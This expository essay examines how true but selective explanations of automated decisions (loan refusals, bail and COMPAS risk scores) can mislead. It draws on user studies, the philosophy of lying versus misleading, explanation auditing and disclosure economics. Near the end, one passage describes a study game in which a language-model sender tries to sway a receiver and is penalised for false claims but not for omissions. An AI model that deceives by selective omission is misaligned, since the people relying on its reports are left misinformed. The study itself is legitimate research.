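Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether explanations of a model could mislead people in a similar way. They first surveyed 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions, asking which facts about a defendant a model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

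The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They also wrote three explanations of it as if-then rules. Each predicted the model's outputs almost perfectly, but they mentioned different facts. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the real model or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

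| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

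Leaving out race and gender made most of the difference. Adding the facts the students wanted had little effect while race and gender were still visible.

An explanation can match a model's decisions while using different facts, because facts about people are often correlated. If everyone in district A, and no one else, speaks a minority language, a rule that took off 20 points for speaking it would reproduce all the lender's decisions without mentioning where anyone lives. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the general point with two perfectly correlated inputs. If the model uses one and the explanation uses the other, the explanation has perfect fidelity, by which they mean only that its outputs agree with the model's.

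Whether such an explanation is true depends on what it claims. The most trusted explanation matched the bail model's outputs about 98% of the time but did not faithfully describe how the model reached them. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, so strictly speaking they had claimed only to summarize the outputs. The warning evidently did not stop most students from trusting the model.

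With about ten students in each group, the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the gap between 70% and 88% could come down to one or two people. Lakkaraju and Bastani report no significance tests. They also had six other students use an interactive program to question the model, for instance about how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

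No direct replication seems to have appeared. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) is the closest later test. It used a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time, which sounds impressive but is less than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everybody would pass. All 83 participants saw candidates' profiles and the model's predictions. One group also saw accuracy figures, and another saw the accuracy figures plus charts and short profiles of similar candidates. All this information was correct, but none of it helped anyone judge whether the model was fair. For example, the profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results but not the model's predictions for them.

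Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also trusted it more than those who saw the least (25.3 against 16.8 on the study's scale). Both groups that saw extra information rated the model fairer on race, at 4.8 out of 7 against 3.9. But the differences in ratings of gender bias, bias in general and ethics were not significant, so the study's evidence is stronger for an effect on trust than for one on judgements of fairness. No participant worked out exactly how the model made its predictions.

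### Is misleading better than lying?

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou imagine a bank that favours one demographic group and truthfully tells a refused applicant that twice the income would have been enough. They write that providers who choose a technically correct explanation to suit themselves keep "a partial ethical stance", unlike those who make one up. Many people feel that misleading is at least better than lying, but philosophers disagree about whether this intuition is sound.

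In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), Jennifer Saul argues that, all else being equal, deliberately misleading someone is no better than lying to them, so a person who feels the need to deceive may as well lie. She allows exceptions in special contexts, and a Times Higher Education review of her book, *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*, mentions the witness box as one. Clea Rees goes further in *Better Lie!*, arguing that misleading is generally worse than lying because a liar needs us to accept only what they assert, while a misleader also exploits our willingness to work out what they meant.

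Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, defends the intuition that lying is worse than misleading. After we catch someone misleading us, we can still rely on what they state outright, though not on what they imply, whereas after we catch someone lying, we can rely on neither. Society therefore has reason to condemn lying more strongly, because it does more to reduce the number of people we can rely on for information.

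Berstler objects that, in a large community, one person's lost credibility rarely deprives anyone of knowledge they need, unless the deceiver is the only witness to something important. A lender that keeps its formula secret is close to being such a witness, so Webber's argument may apply better to lenders than to most people. Berstler argues instead that lying is unfair. Words keep their meanings because speakers generally assert only what they believe, and a liar benefits from that convention without doing a fair share to maintain it. Someone who misleads with a true sentence respects the convention, though Berstler still thinks misleading people is usually wrong.

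The dispute over the income letter, then, is mostly about how bad the letter is. If the lender wrote it to hide the district, even the arguments for the lender show only that the lender could have done something worse.

### Who is responsible for the inference?

The lender might reply that it told the applicant about her income and that she drew the conclusion about her address herself. Berstler quotes a general version of this defence from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that people are, at least in some cases, responsible for the mistaken inferences they draw from others' true statements.

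One objection is that if the lender meant the applicant to think that her address was irrelevant, she understood the message correctly, and her mistake was to trust it, which is the same mistake the victim of a lie makes. Webber adds that she could hardly avoid the inference, since people in a conversation have to assume that the other side is cooperating. Leth (2022) points out in *Lying and Misleading in Context* that if listeners are responsible for whatever they infer, it becomes practically impossible to hold speakers responsible.

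Someone who sets a trap does wrong even if the victim is careless. In Berstler's example, Pam puts warning signs around a dangerous building site. If Gertrude ignores them and breaks her leg, the fault may well be Gertrude's. But if Pam put up the signs because she knew Gertrude could not resist defying them, Pam has still done wrong.

A lender could add that "other factors may also have contributed". That would weaken the implication that the stated reason was the whole explanation, but it would give the applicant little to act on because it would not tell her which factor to ask about.

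Webber's solution is for listeners to ask questions. The British interviewer Jeremy Paxman once put the same yes-or-no question to the politician Michael Howard twelve times, until it was obvious that Howard was avoiding it. An applicant could likewise ask whether her address had counted or, if she did not already suspect that her district mattered, whether there were any other relevant facts. If the lender said no, it would be lying, and a regulator who later obtained the formula could show that it had lied.

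But this works only if somebody has to answer her. Svea Ekonomi at first gave no reasons to the man it had refused in Finland. Even if a lender does answer, an applicant who cannot inspect the model cannot check the reply. The claim that listeners are responsible for their inferences is therefore weakest for the applicant. It is stronger for an investor who received the full formula before buying the loans and did not read it, or for a regulator with the power to demand it.

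### A test for the lender's letters

Since checking each sentence for truth is not enough, a lender could ask three questions about a letter before sending it:

1. What would this audience come to believe?
2. Is that belief false?
3. Would the truth change what they do?

The income letter fails because it would lead the applicant to believe, falsely, that her address made no difference, and if she knew the truth she could contest the refusal. Not every false belief matters this much. An applicant who learns that she scored 40 may wrongly assume that the scale stops at 100, but she would do the same thing if she knew it didn't.

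The letter that gives only her score may leave her with no belief about the district, so the lender should instead ask whether she is missing a fact that would change what she does. The letter does omit such a fact.

To answer the first question, the lender could show its letter to people like the applicant and ask them whether a different address would have changed the decision. Rereading the letter itself would not be enough. For the third question, the lender could use the design of the bail experiment, in which some people saw the explanation and others saw the model. If many more readers would contest the refusal after seeing the formula than after seeing the letter, the letter leaves out something that matters to them. The lender may still have a reason to withhold that information, such as the risk that applicants will give false addresses, but it can no longer claim that the omission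 was harmless.

Whether a true explanation misleads also depends on what the audience already knows. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) studied models that were biased either through gender itself or through a stand-in for it, the person's university. It treated telling people about the bias and telling them about the stand-in as separate disclosures. The applicant probably knows who lives in district A, but an investor in another country could read about a penalty for "district A" without realising that it falls mainly on an ethnic minority.

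## When explanations given to different people are consistent

An applicant who can't tell from one letter whether it misleads her may learn more by comparing it with what the lender told other people. If the lender cites income to her, years in the job to the investor and the district to the regulator, she will find nothing false by comparing them, because all three statements are true of the formula. Other sets of explanations would prove inconsistent, though in some sets the inconsistency appears only when someone compares a great many explanations.

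### Four levels of consistency

Every informative explanation excludes some decision rules. If the lender writes that 20,000 euros more would have got the applicant the loan, that excludes any rule that would still refuse her at 60,000 euros. On this view, consistency has four levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No contradiction | Any two of the explanations could be true together. |
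| A possible rule | At least one decision rule would make all of them true. |
| The actual rule | The rule that the lender used makes all of them true. |
| Every case | The actual rule also makes true whatever the lender told people about its other decisions. |

A set of explanations is consistent if all of them are true under at least one possible rule. If R(e) is the set of rules under which explanation e is true, this means that the sets R(e) have at least one rule in common. The explanations are also truthful if the actual rule is among those they share.

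Comparing explanations two at a time isn't enough to establish this. Suppose the lender makes three statements:

- To the applicant: "With 20,000 euros more a year, you would have received the loan."
- To an investor who buys loans from other districts: "Outside district A, we approve nobody with less than six years in the job."
- To the regulator: "Where people live makes no difference to our decisions."

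Any two of these statements could be true together, but not all three. For instance, the applicant's and the investor's are consistent if the lender is more lenient in district A. But the applicant would get the loan in district A with 60,000 euros and four years in the job. If addresses make no difference, she would also get it elsewhere, which contradicts the investor's statement.

Explanations can also be consistent but false. A lender could tell the applicant, the regulator and the investor the same invented rule without contradicting itself. It could also tell all three the truth about this refusal and invent a reason for the next one, so the strictest level covers every case.

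Feature attributions that use different reference groups can seem to contradict each other even when they are consistent. Suppose a lender told an applicant that her district lowered her score by 18 points, and told the regulator that it had no effect. The lender would appear to be contradicting itself unless it named the reference group used in each explanation.

A provider can also stay consistent easily by saying very little. For example, a lender's statement "We considered your overall financial position" is compatible with almost any decision rule, so it will rarely contradict anything else the lender writes.

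### A decision as inputs, rule and outcome

*Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) formally defines what it means to deceive someone about a decision. It represents a decision as a triple (x, f, y), in which the rule f turns the inputs x into the outcome y. For the refusal, x is an income of 40,000 euros, four years in the job and an address in district A; f is the lender's formula with its threshold of 60; and y is "refused".

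People who judge a decision apply some standard to it. Abramowitz and Mattei call this an axiom, and it divides all possible decisions into those that obey it and those that violate it. They then define three terms:

- A decision is *transparent* to a person who has enough information to tell whether it obeys their standard.
- A statement about a decision is *deceptive* if it contains information implying a different triple from the real one.
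- The deception is *material* to a person if the real triple and the implied one would get different verdicts under their standard.

Whether a decision is transparent therefore depends on who is looking at it. An investor who only demands that nobody earning under 30,000 euros gets a loan needs to see incomes and outcomes, but not the formula. A false account of the formula wouldn't matter to that investor. The applicant may believe that a lender must ignore where people live, and she can't judge whether this one did without knowing the formula.

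These definitions don't depend on the speaker's intentions or on whether anyone believes the statement, so they can be applied without settling whether the lender meant to mislead. Whether the income letter is deceptive depends on what "implying" covers. The letter is true of the real rule, so it is not deceptive if "implying" covers only what follows logically. If the word also covers what a reasonable reader would infer, the letter is deceptive, and materially so for an applicant who objects to the district penalty. On either reading, the letter leaves the decision opaque to her.

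Materiality also concerns only whether a person accepts the decision. Suppose the lender admits to the district penalty but gives the threshold as 70,000 euros instead of 60,000. An applicant who objects to any district penalty would reject both the real rule and the stated one, so the deception is immaterial by this definition. But she would spend time trying to reach 70,000 euros when 60,000 would be enough.

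### Two people, two accounts

Abramowitz and Mattei show how a provider could give two people conflicting accounts of one decision without either noticing. Their abstract example has two possible inputs and two possible outcomes. In a loan version, a lender can approve or refuse each of two applicants, so there are four possible rules.

| Rule | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Refuse | Refuse |
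| f₂ | Refuse | Approve |
| f₃ | Approve | Refuse |
| f₄ | Approve | Approve |

The lender refuses the first applicant. One critic accepts this refusal only if the lender used f₁, under which it would have refused both applicants. Another accepts it only if the lender used f₂, under which it would have refused only the first. The lender tells the first critic that it used f₁ and the second that it used f₂. Both rules lead to the refusal, so each account fits everything the critics can see. But the lender cannot have used both rules, so it has materially deceived at least one of them.

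Abramowitz and Mattei call this *counterfactual deception*, because the false part concerns what would have happened with different inputs. They say the critics could discover it by auditing the rule, seeing each other's explanations, or receiving explanations of further decisions that have to fit the earlier ones.

The same problem can arise when a rule behaves like a simpler one in some cases. In one voting example, a group elects the candidate who beats every rival head to head. If no such candidate exists, it uses the Borda rule, which awards points for each place in a ranking. One member insists on the Borda rule. In a year when the group falls back on it, the organisers could tell this member that they used the Borda rule. The winner would be the same, but the statement would be deceptive because the organisers would have used a different method if one candidate had beaten every rival.

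### The same refusal under two rules

The lender could exploit its formula in this way by telling the applicant that it ignores districts and requires 80 points. Her income and years in the job give her 40 + 20 = 60 points, so the invented rule also leads to a refusal.

| Person | Real rule (60 needed) | Stated rule (80 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant: district A, 40,000 euros, 4 years | 40, refused | 60, refused |
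| A neighbour: district A, 60,000 euros, 4 years | 60, approved | 80, approved |
| Outside district A, 60,000 euros, 4 years | 80, approved | 80, approved |
| Outside district A, 45,000 euros, 4 years | 65, approved | 65, refused |

The last person got the loan, which the stated rule forbids. No single letter could reveal this.

The applicant could ask all her neighbours and find nothing wrong. For anyone in district A, losing 20 points and needing 60 is the same as losing none and needing 80, so the two rules always give the same result there. They give different results only for people outside the district who have at least 60 points but fewer than 80. Those people got their loans, so they have little reason to complain or to compare letters with someone in district A.

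*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that a person with only one decision and one explanation cannot detect an invented rule, because the provider can always construct an innocent rule that gives that person the same result. The paper compares the provider to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives a more acceptable reason. If he blames someone's white shoes, the lie is exposed only if he lets in another guest wearing white shoes.

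The best evidence is an *incoherent pair*, Le Merrer and Trédan's term for two people who match on everything the provider could legitimately use but receive different decisions. In the loan case, someone outside district A with 40,000 euros and four years in the job scores exactly 60 and gets the loan. The applicant has the same income and years but was refused, so the approval refutes every rule based only on those two factors. The person earning 45,000 refutes the 80-point rule but not the vaguer claim that the applicant's "income and time in the job were too low", because the lender could answer that this person earns more, so a precise falsehood is easier to catch. Le Merrer and Trédan found few incoherent pairs in a model trained on German credit data.

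### Pooling the letters

Applicants might be better able to check their explanations if hundreds of them shared their decisions and explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data such a group would need. It treats an explanation as a simple rule together with the region of similar cases the rule is supposed to cover. The group checks each rule against the decisions about other people in that rule's region, so it needs several people in each region.

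The amount of data required is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region. If a letter covers one applicant in 10,000, a pool of 10,000 people would contain on average only one other person to test it on. With many inputs, the regions can become tiny. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which a simple linear explanation must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the cases it covers or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion.

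They conclude that a collective of users, even one organised by a campaign group, can never guarantee that a provider's explanations are trustworthy, and that someone with more access to the model has to check them. The conclusion is strongest for models with many inputs. They accept that people can audit some rule-based explanations for ordinary tabular data, and their framework doesn't cover SHAP.

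The invented 80-point rule is unusually easy to catch because it is supposed to cover every applicant, so one counterexample disproves it. A more careful liar would write about "applicants in circumstances like yours". Passing the check also wouldn't prove honesty. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call it necessary but not sufficient, since explanations that match the model can still mislead in other ways.

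### How to justify almost any decision

*How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) tests what a provider acting in bad faith could get away with, first when people see only their own explanations and then when they share them. The data came from people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whose risk of reoffending had been scored by a program called COMPAS. After cleaning, the data covered 6,172 people. The researchers used 4,937 of these cases as a public record of past decisions and the other 1,235 as test cases that needed justifying.

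The justifications all had the same form: people with certain characteristics are significantly more, or less, likely to reoffend than arrested people in general. Each had to meet three conditions.

- It was *simple* if it used no more than two facts about the person (three in a second version).
- It was *verifiable* if a standard significance test on the past cases confirmed it.
- It was *relevant* if it fitted the person's own record and supported the decision.

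The facts could include earlier convictions and the current charge, but not age, sex or race. The researchers tried every combination of allowed facts and kept those that passed the test as justifications. With that many combinations, some will pass by luck. A person who receives one justification can confirm it in the public record but can't see how many other combinations the provider tried.

Zhou and Joachims then applied the method to four decision systems. One used the original COMPAS predictions, and one was an "oracle" that always correctly predicted who would reoffend. A third, which they labelled racist, sorted people by race and rated the same proportion high-risk as COMPAS. The fourth rated the same proportion high-risk at random.

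When justifications could use two facts, more than 68% of the test cases (846 of 1,235) had usable justifications for both "high risk" and "low risk", so the provider could defend either decision. It could justify 88% of the racist system's decisions, 91% of the original system's, 92% of the oracle's, and even 83% of random decisions. People could therefore learn almost nothing from a good-looking justification about which system had judged them.

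A decision-maker can justify opposite decisions about the same person because everyone belongs to many groups. A loan applicant might belong both to the group of people with steady jobs, who repay more often than average, and to the group with modest incomes, who repay less often. The lender can truthfully cite whichever statistic supports its decision.

The justifications also describe how people behave, not how the system decides. They could all be true even if the system used only race. They conflict only when a reader takes each one as a policy the provider applies to everyone.

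### What happened when everyone shared

In the second part of the study, all the cases, decisions and justifications were public. Zhou and Joachims programmed the provider to choose one justification per person and to avoid conflicts with similar past cases where it could. To count the remaining conflicts, they used two measures from *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022).

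Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate the measures with a program that identifies landscapes in photographs. If the program labels a picture "savannah" and its explanation is that the picture contains a zebra, it should give the same label to every other picture with that explanation. They call this *consistency*, in a narrower sense than the levels above. *Sufficiency* is stricter because it requires the label "savannah" for every picture that contains a zebra, even if the program explained that picture's label by a baobab tree. Each measure is the proportion of cases in which the labels agree.

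When the provider could stay silent about decisions it could not support, consistency was guaranteed to be 100%. When it had to explain every decision, using up to two facts, consistency was 90% for the original system and 89% for the racist one, so neither figure would reveal much about whether a system was racist.

Sufficiency detected many more conflicts, but it did so everywhere. The table shows results with up to three facts and a provider that could stay silent. In the last column, Zhou and Joachims also let justifications mention race.

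| Decision system | Decisions justified | Sufficiency without race | Sufficiency with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original COMPAS | 92% | 67% | 69% |
| Racist | 88% | 62% | 92% |
| Oracle | 92% | 67% | 68% |
| Random | 83% | 50% | 50% |

For the original system, an average justification agreed with the decisions in only about two thirds of the cases to which it applied. The racist system's justifications agreed only slightly less often. Most of the conflict arose because the justifications had to be simple, and a statement about two or three facts will apply to many people whom the system treated differently for other reasons. An auditor who saw a figure of 62% could not tell whether it came from a cover-up or an honest attempt to be brief. Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold separating the two.

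Adding race did separate the systems. Sufficiency rose by 30 percentage points for the racist system and by less than two for the others. Zhou and Joachims remain cautious, partly because the figure rose a little for every system and partly because more of the justifications were then given to only one person, which makes them less useful for finding patterns across cases. Still, a 30-point rise looks like a useful warning. The lender's formula would probably produce a smaller rise, because its district penalty changes the decision only for people near the threshold, whereas the racist system used only race.

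This successful test did not use the provider's justifications. An auditor needs only the cases and the decisions to try out their own explanations. Zhou and Joachims therefore suggest that open records of decisions may help auditors more than a right to an explanation would.

The study is limited because it simulated the people who received the justifications and assumed that any simple, verifiable and relevant justification would satisfy them. It also used only one dataset and a deliberately crude kind of explanation, which a regulator could forbid, for example by requiring statements about what the system does instead of statistics about people.

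### Summaries that hold for every past case

*Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Rudin and Shaposhnik, 2023) proposes a stricter requirement, that a lender may give a rule as its explanation only if the model made the same prediction for every past applicant who fits the rule. In an example from *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a model rates someone as high-risk, and the explanation is a short list of conditions. All 700 earlier applicants who met those conditions had also been rated high-risk.

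Such rules can be short and still cover many people. In a 2019 version of their paper, Rudin and Shaposhnik tested the method on 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, using several kinds of model. Their best algorithm produced rules with 2.14 conditions on average, and 95% of the rules had three or fewer. The rules covered 1,020 past applicants on average, though a tenth of them covered 29 or fewer.

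The requirement would stop the lender from using its invented rule, because it could not say that it refuses everyone below 80 once its records include the approved applicant with 65 points. The requirement would also prevent most of the conflicts that Zhou and Joachims found, because a rule could not apply to past cases with different outcomes.

It would not stop the lender from hiding the district. Consider this explanation:

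"We have refused every past applicant who earned 40,000 euros or less and had four years or less in the job."

Outside district A, such a person scores at most 60, and reaches 60 only with exactly 40,000 euros and exactly four years. If nobody with those exact figures has applied from outside the district, the statement is true of every past case. It has two conditions, probably covers many people, and doesn't mention where anyone lives. The applicant would still reasonably conclude that her address made no difference.

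Rudin and Shaposhnik use the term "summary-explanation" because a summary can be true even if the model doesn't use the facts it mentions.

Past cases also leave room for conflicts about future ones. Suppose the lender's records contain nobody from outside district A who had exactly four years in the job and earned between 35,000 and 40,000 euros. Counting in whole years, two rules then hold for every past case:

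- The lender refused everyone who earned 40,000 euros or less and had four years or less in the job.
- The lender approved everyone outside district A who earned at least 35,000 euros and had at least four years in the job.

If someone from outside the district applies with 38,000 euros and four years, both rules cover the case and give opposite answers. The real score is 58, so the lender refuses. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) finds more generally that explanations a program builds from a dataset, rather than from all possible cases, can conflict with one another, and some may be wrong.

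A provider can avoid such conflicts by choosing all its explanations together. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) proves that only such methods can both explain every case in the data and guarantee that no two explanations conflict. A consistent set always exists, because the provider can explain each decision by listing everything it knows about the person. But such a list is hardly an explanation, and even a shorter consistent set may have to include conditions that a letter written on its own could omit. The lender would also need to fix its explanations in advance or check each new one against all those already sent.

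### One record with several answers

*Explanation for Whom?* (2026) proposes a single record of a decision that answers several legitimate questions about it, as an alternative to giving everybody one explanation or each audience a separate one. Each answer has a label and comes from the same decision, and the record shows where the answers diverge. The paper calls this property *hospitality*.

For the refusal, such a record might look like this.

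| Question | Answer | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| What could the applicant do to get the loan? | Earn 20,000 euros more, or stay in her job for four more years | Her address stays the same |
| Did her address affect the decision? | Yes. It cost her 20 points, and without the penalty she would have got the loan | Her income and job stay the same |
| Why did she score less than people the lender usually approves? | District 18 points, income 15, years in the job 10 | Comparison with all approved applicants |
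| Why did she score less than her neighbours? | Income 12 points, years in the job 5, district 0 | Comparison with all applicants from district A |

The last two answers give different figures for the district, and the record would include the reason for the difference. An applicant who had asked only how she could get the loan would see from the record that someone else might ask about her address. This addresses the main weakness of telling people to ask better questions, which is that they may not know what to ask. The lender would also find it much harder to defend the income letter as a mere summary, because it would have written down the fact that the letter left out.

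The proposal depends on who decides which questions are legitimate. A lender that drew up the list itself could omit the question about addresses, and nothing else in the record would reveal the omission. A regulator could prescribe a minimum list. But a lender that showed each audience only some of the answers, perhaps to deter false addresses, would again be disclosing selectively. An auditor could still compare each letter with the full record, which would make it harder for the lender to contradict itself.

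A single record doesn't guarantee that its answers are true. The lender could fill in every row from its invented 80-point rule, and the answers would still agree with one another. To catch that, an auditor would have to test the record against decisions about other people, especially people outside district A, or the lender would have to prove cryptographically that it used the same model for everybody.

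## What a provider gains by telling audiences different things

A lender that could show everyone the same record of a refused loan may still prefer to write each audience a separate letter. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1980s, usually in salesmen, managers or politicians. Their answers depend heavily on whether the readers can check what they are told.

### When nobody can check

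Cheap talk is talk that has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff, binds nobody and cannot be verified. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked when an audience can believe such talk and how a second audience changes the answer.

Suppose the lender is explaining why its threshold is as high as 60. Either it is short of money this year and will lower the threshold to 40 next year, or 60 is its permanent policy. The refused applicant, who scored 40, should wait and reapply if the threshold is temporary, and try another lender if it is permanent. The regulator would inspect the lender only if it was about to accept weaker borrowers. Neither the applicant nor the regulator can see the lender's plans.

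For each audience and each of the two situations, we can ask how much better off the lender is if the audience acts on the truth than if it acts on the opposite. Call these gains a₁ and a₂ for the applicant, and r₁ and r₂ for the regulator, where 1 stands for a temporary threshold and 2 for a permanent one. A lender whose gain is negative would rather lie. A reader can rely on a letter only if the lender would tell the truth in both situations, which gives three conditions:

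- A private letter to the applicant is credible if a₁ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ 0.
- A private letter to the regulator is credible if r₁ ≥ 0 and r₂ ≥ 0.
- A public letter is credible if a₁ + r₁ ≥ 0 and a₂ + r₂ ≥ 0.

The public condition uses sums because one letter influences both readers, and Farrell and Gibbons assume that the lender adds up what it gets from each. In the table, the first number in each pair is for a temporary threshold and the second for a permanent one.

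| Case | Gains with the applicant | Gains with the regulator | Sums | Who can believe a private letter | Is a public letter credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided discipline | 3, −1 | 1, 2 | 4, 1 | The regulator | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −2 | −1, 4 | 2, 2 | Neither | Yes |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, 1 | −2, 2 | The applicant | No |

Under one-sided discipline, the lender wants the applicant to wait even if the threshold is permanent, perhaps because she keeps her savings with the lender in the meantime. It would tell her the threshold is "temporary" either way, so a private letter gives her no information. But the lender wants the regulator to know the truth. If both read the same letter, a lender with a permanent threshold would gain 1 by misleading the applicant and lose 2 by misleading the regulator, so it tells the truth and the applicant can believe it.

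Under mutual discipline, the lender wants the applicant to hear "temporary" and the regulator to hear "permanent", whichever is true, so a private letter to either is uninformative. But the lender can't say both things in a single letter to both of them, and in each situation it does better by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants bond-raters to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low.

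Under subversion, the lender is honest with the applicant in private because it wants her back only if it would accept her. But an inspection would cost it much more than her business is worth, so if the regulator also reads the letter, the lender will call the threshold permanent whether or not it is. Neither reader then learns anything. Job references can have the same problem, since a referee may be less honest if the applicant will read the letter.

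### What a same-letter rule would do

A rule that everyone must get the same explanation would replace the two private conditions with the public one. This can't do harm if the lender would have been honest with each reader separately, because two non-negative gains can't add up to a loss. Otherwise, the effect depends on the size of the lender's gains and losses. If the lender under one-sided discipline stood to lose 3 instead of 1 by telling the applicant that the threshold was permanent, the second sum would be −1, and the regulator would no longer get the honest report it used to get in private.

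The district penalty may well be a case of subversion. If the lender does not expect the applicant to complain and would rather not process another application that will fail, a clerk might tell her over the phone that her address counted against her. The clerk would not put this in a letter that the regulator will also read, so under a same-letter rule the applicant would not learn the truth and the regulator would learn nothing either. But this problem arises only because the regulator relies on the letter. If it can inspect the formula, its reaction no longer depends on what the lender tells the applicant, and the lender loses nothing more by being frank with her. A same-letter rule is therefore much safer when the regulator also has a right of inspection.

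The rule would also have to require some content, because a lender can comply by telling everyone nothing. In the model, it is always possible that the lender's words carry no information, and sometimes the lender prefers this outcome. Suppose, using the numbers for mutual discipline, that without any information the applicant would wait and the regulator would leave the lender alone, as the lender wants. By saying nothing, the lender gets 3 when the threshold is temporary and 4 when it is permanent, whereas it would get 2 in either case by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons expect a speaker in this position to refuse to speak in public, although it may be happy to make meaningless statements in private.

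Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* provides some experimental support for the idea that a second listener matters. In laboratory games with one sender and several receivers, more information got through when credible communication was possible in theory than when only uninformative messages were, and adding an audience changed what the sender communicated to the first one.

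The reassuring half of the theory is weaker when there are more than two possible situations. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, extended the model to three situations and found cases in which the sender can inform the receivers in private although no public message is credible. If both private messages revealed everything, a public message that did the same would also be credible, so in these cases at least one private message must be vague about some of the possibilities. A lender could have many possible reasons for its threshold, so these cases may be common.

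Public messages are more effective when the audience decides by voting. *Going Public* (2026) proves that a principal can achieve any outcome with public messages to voters that it could achieve with private ones, given the same test of the facts. If a committee of investors were voting on whether to fund the lender, the lender would therefore gain nothing by messaging them privately. An applicant and a regulator act separately, so the result may not apply to them.

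### When silence counts as bad news

Many of the facts about a refusal can be checked by someone. A lender that can't get away with a false statement can still be vague or say nothing, but Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under some conditions this does not help the lender. Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument a year earlier.

Suppose a lender may deduct 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 points for an address in district A, and the regulator thinks the five figures equally likely. The lender wants the regulator to think the deduction is small, and it can either prove its figure or stay silent. If every lender stayed silent, the regulator would assume the average, 10, so lenders that deduct 0 or 5 would do better to prove their figures. Silence would then mean 10, 15 or 20, which average 15, so a lender that deducts 10 would prove its figure too. That would leave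 15 and 20, which average 17.5, so a lender that deducts 15 would do the same. Only a lender that deducts 20 would stay silent, and the regulator could infer its figure from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

In Milgrom's proof, a salesman may hide data about a product but not misreport it. He can always show everything, so he hides something only if the buyer will think at least as well of the product as they would with all the data. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives won't overrate the product on average. Both can be true only if hiding data never improves the buyer's opinion.

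The argument works only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) set out to explain why managers are reluctant to release forecasts even when doing so would not help a competitor. In Dye's model, a manager may have no forecast to release, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for managers who have no forecast.

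A lender with a complicated model may likewise never have worked out how many points it deducts for an address in district A. Finland's financial supervisor found lenders that had never checked their scoring against equality law. Suppose that of every 100 lenders, 50 are silent because they don't know their deduction, which averages 10 points, and 20 are silent because they are hiding a deduction of 15 or 20. The regulator's best estimate for a silent lender is then about 12 points, so lenders that deduct 15 or 20 benefit from staying silent.

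If instead 90% of lenders know their figure, silence is much more suspicious, and the estimate for a silent lender rises to about 16. A lender that deducts 15 would then rather admit it, and only those that deduct 20 still hide their figure. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, prove the general version, in which silence looks worse the more likely it is that the speaker has something to disclose. Requiring lenders to measure the effect of addresses would therefore lead more of them to disclose it, even if they didn't have to publish the result.

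Unravelling requires more of the refused applicant than of the regulator. The applicant can hold the lender's silence about her address against the lender only if she suspects that addresses can affect the decision. Even an investor who suspects this may misread the silence because, as Kartik and colleagues note, a company that informs its investors may inform regulators and rivals at the same time. An investor who hears nothing about district A can't tell whether the loans are bad or the lender is afraid of the ombudsman.

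Lack of space also protects the lender. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, and in one outcome the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. A refusal letter with room for only one of three reasons is similar. A reader who understood this would conclude that the omitted reasons make the lender look no better than the income rule does, but she still wouldn't know that her address was one of them.

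Real letters mix checkable and uncheckable statements. *Verification Required* (2026) builds this mixture into a game between two language models. A sender tries to influence a prediction, and a receiver can verify some of the sender's claims. The sender is penalized if a perfect check contradicts an explicit claim, but faces no comparable penalty for leaving the claim out. The game's designers chose this penalty to make lies less attractive than omission, and many real penalties for false statements must have this as a side effect.

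In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), being checkable can help or hurt the sender, depending on what the sender and receiver want. A lender that applies no district penalty might welcome an inspection, because otherwise people have little reason to believe it.

### Whether rivals bring out the truth

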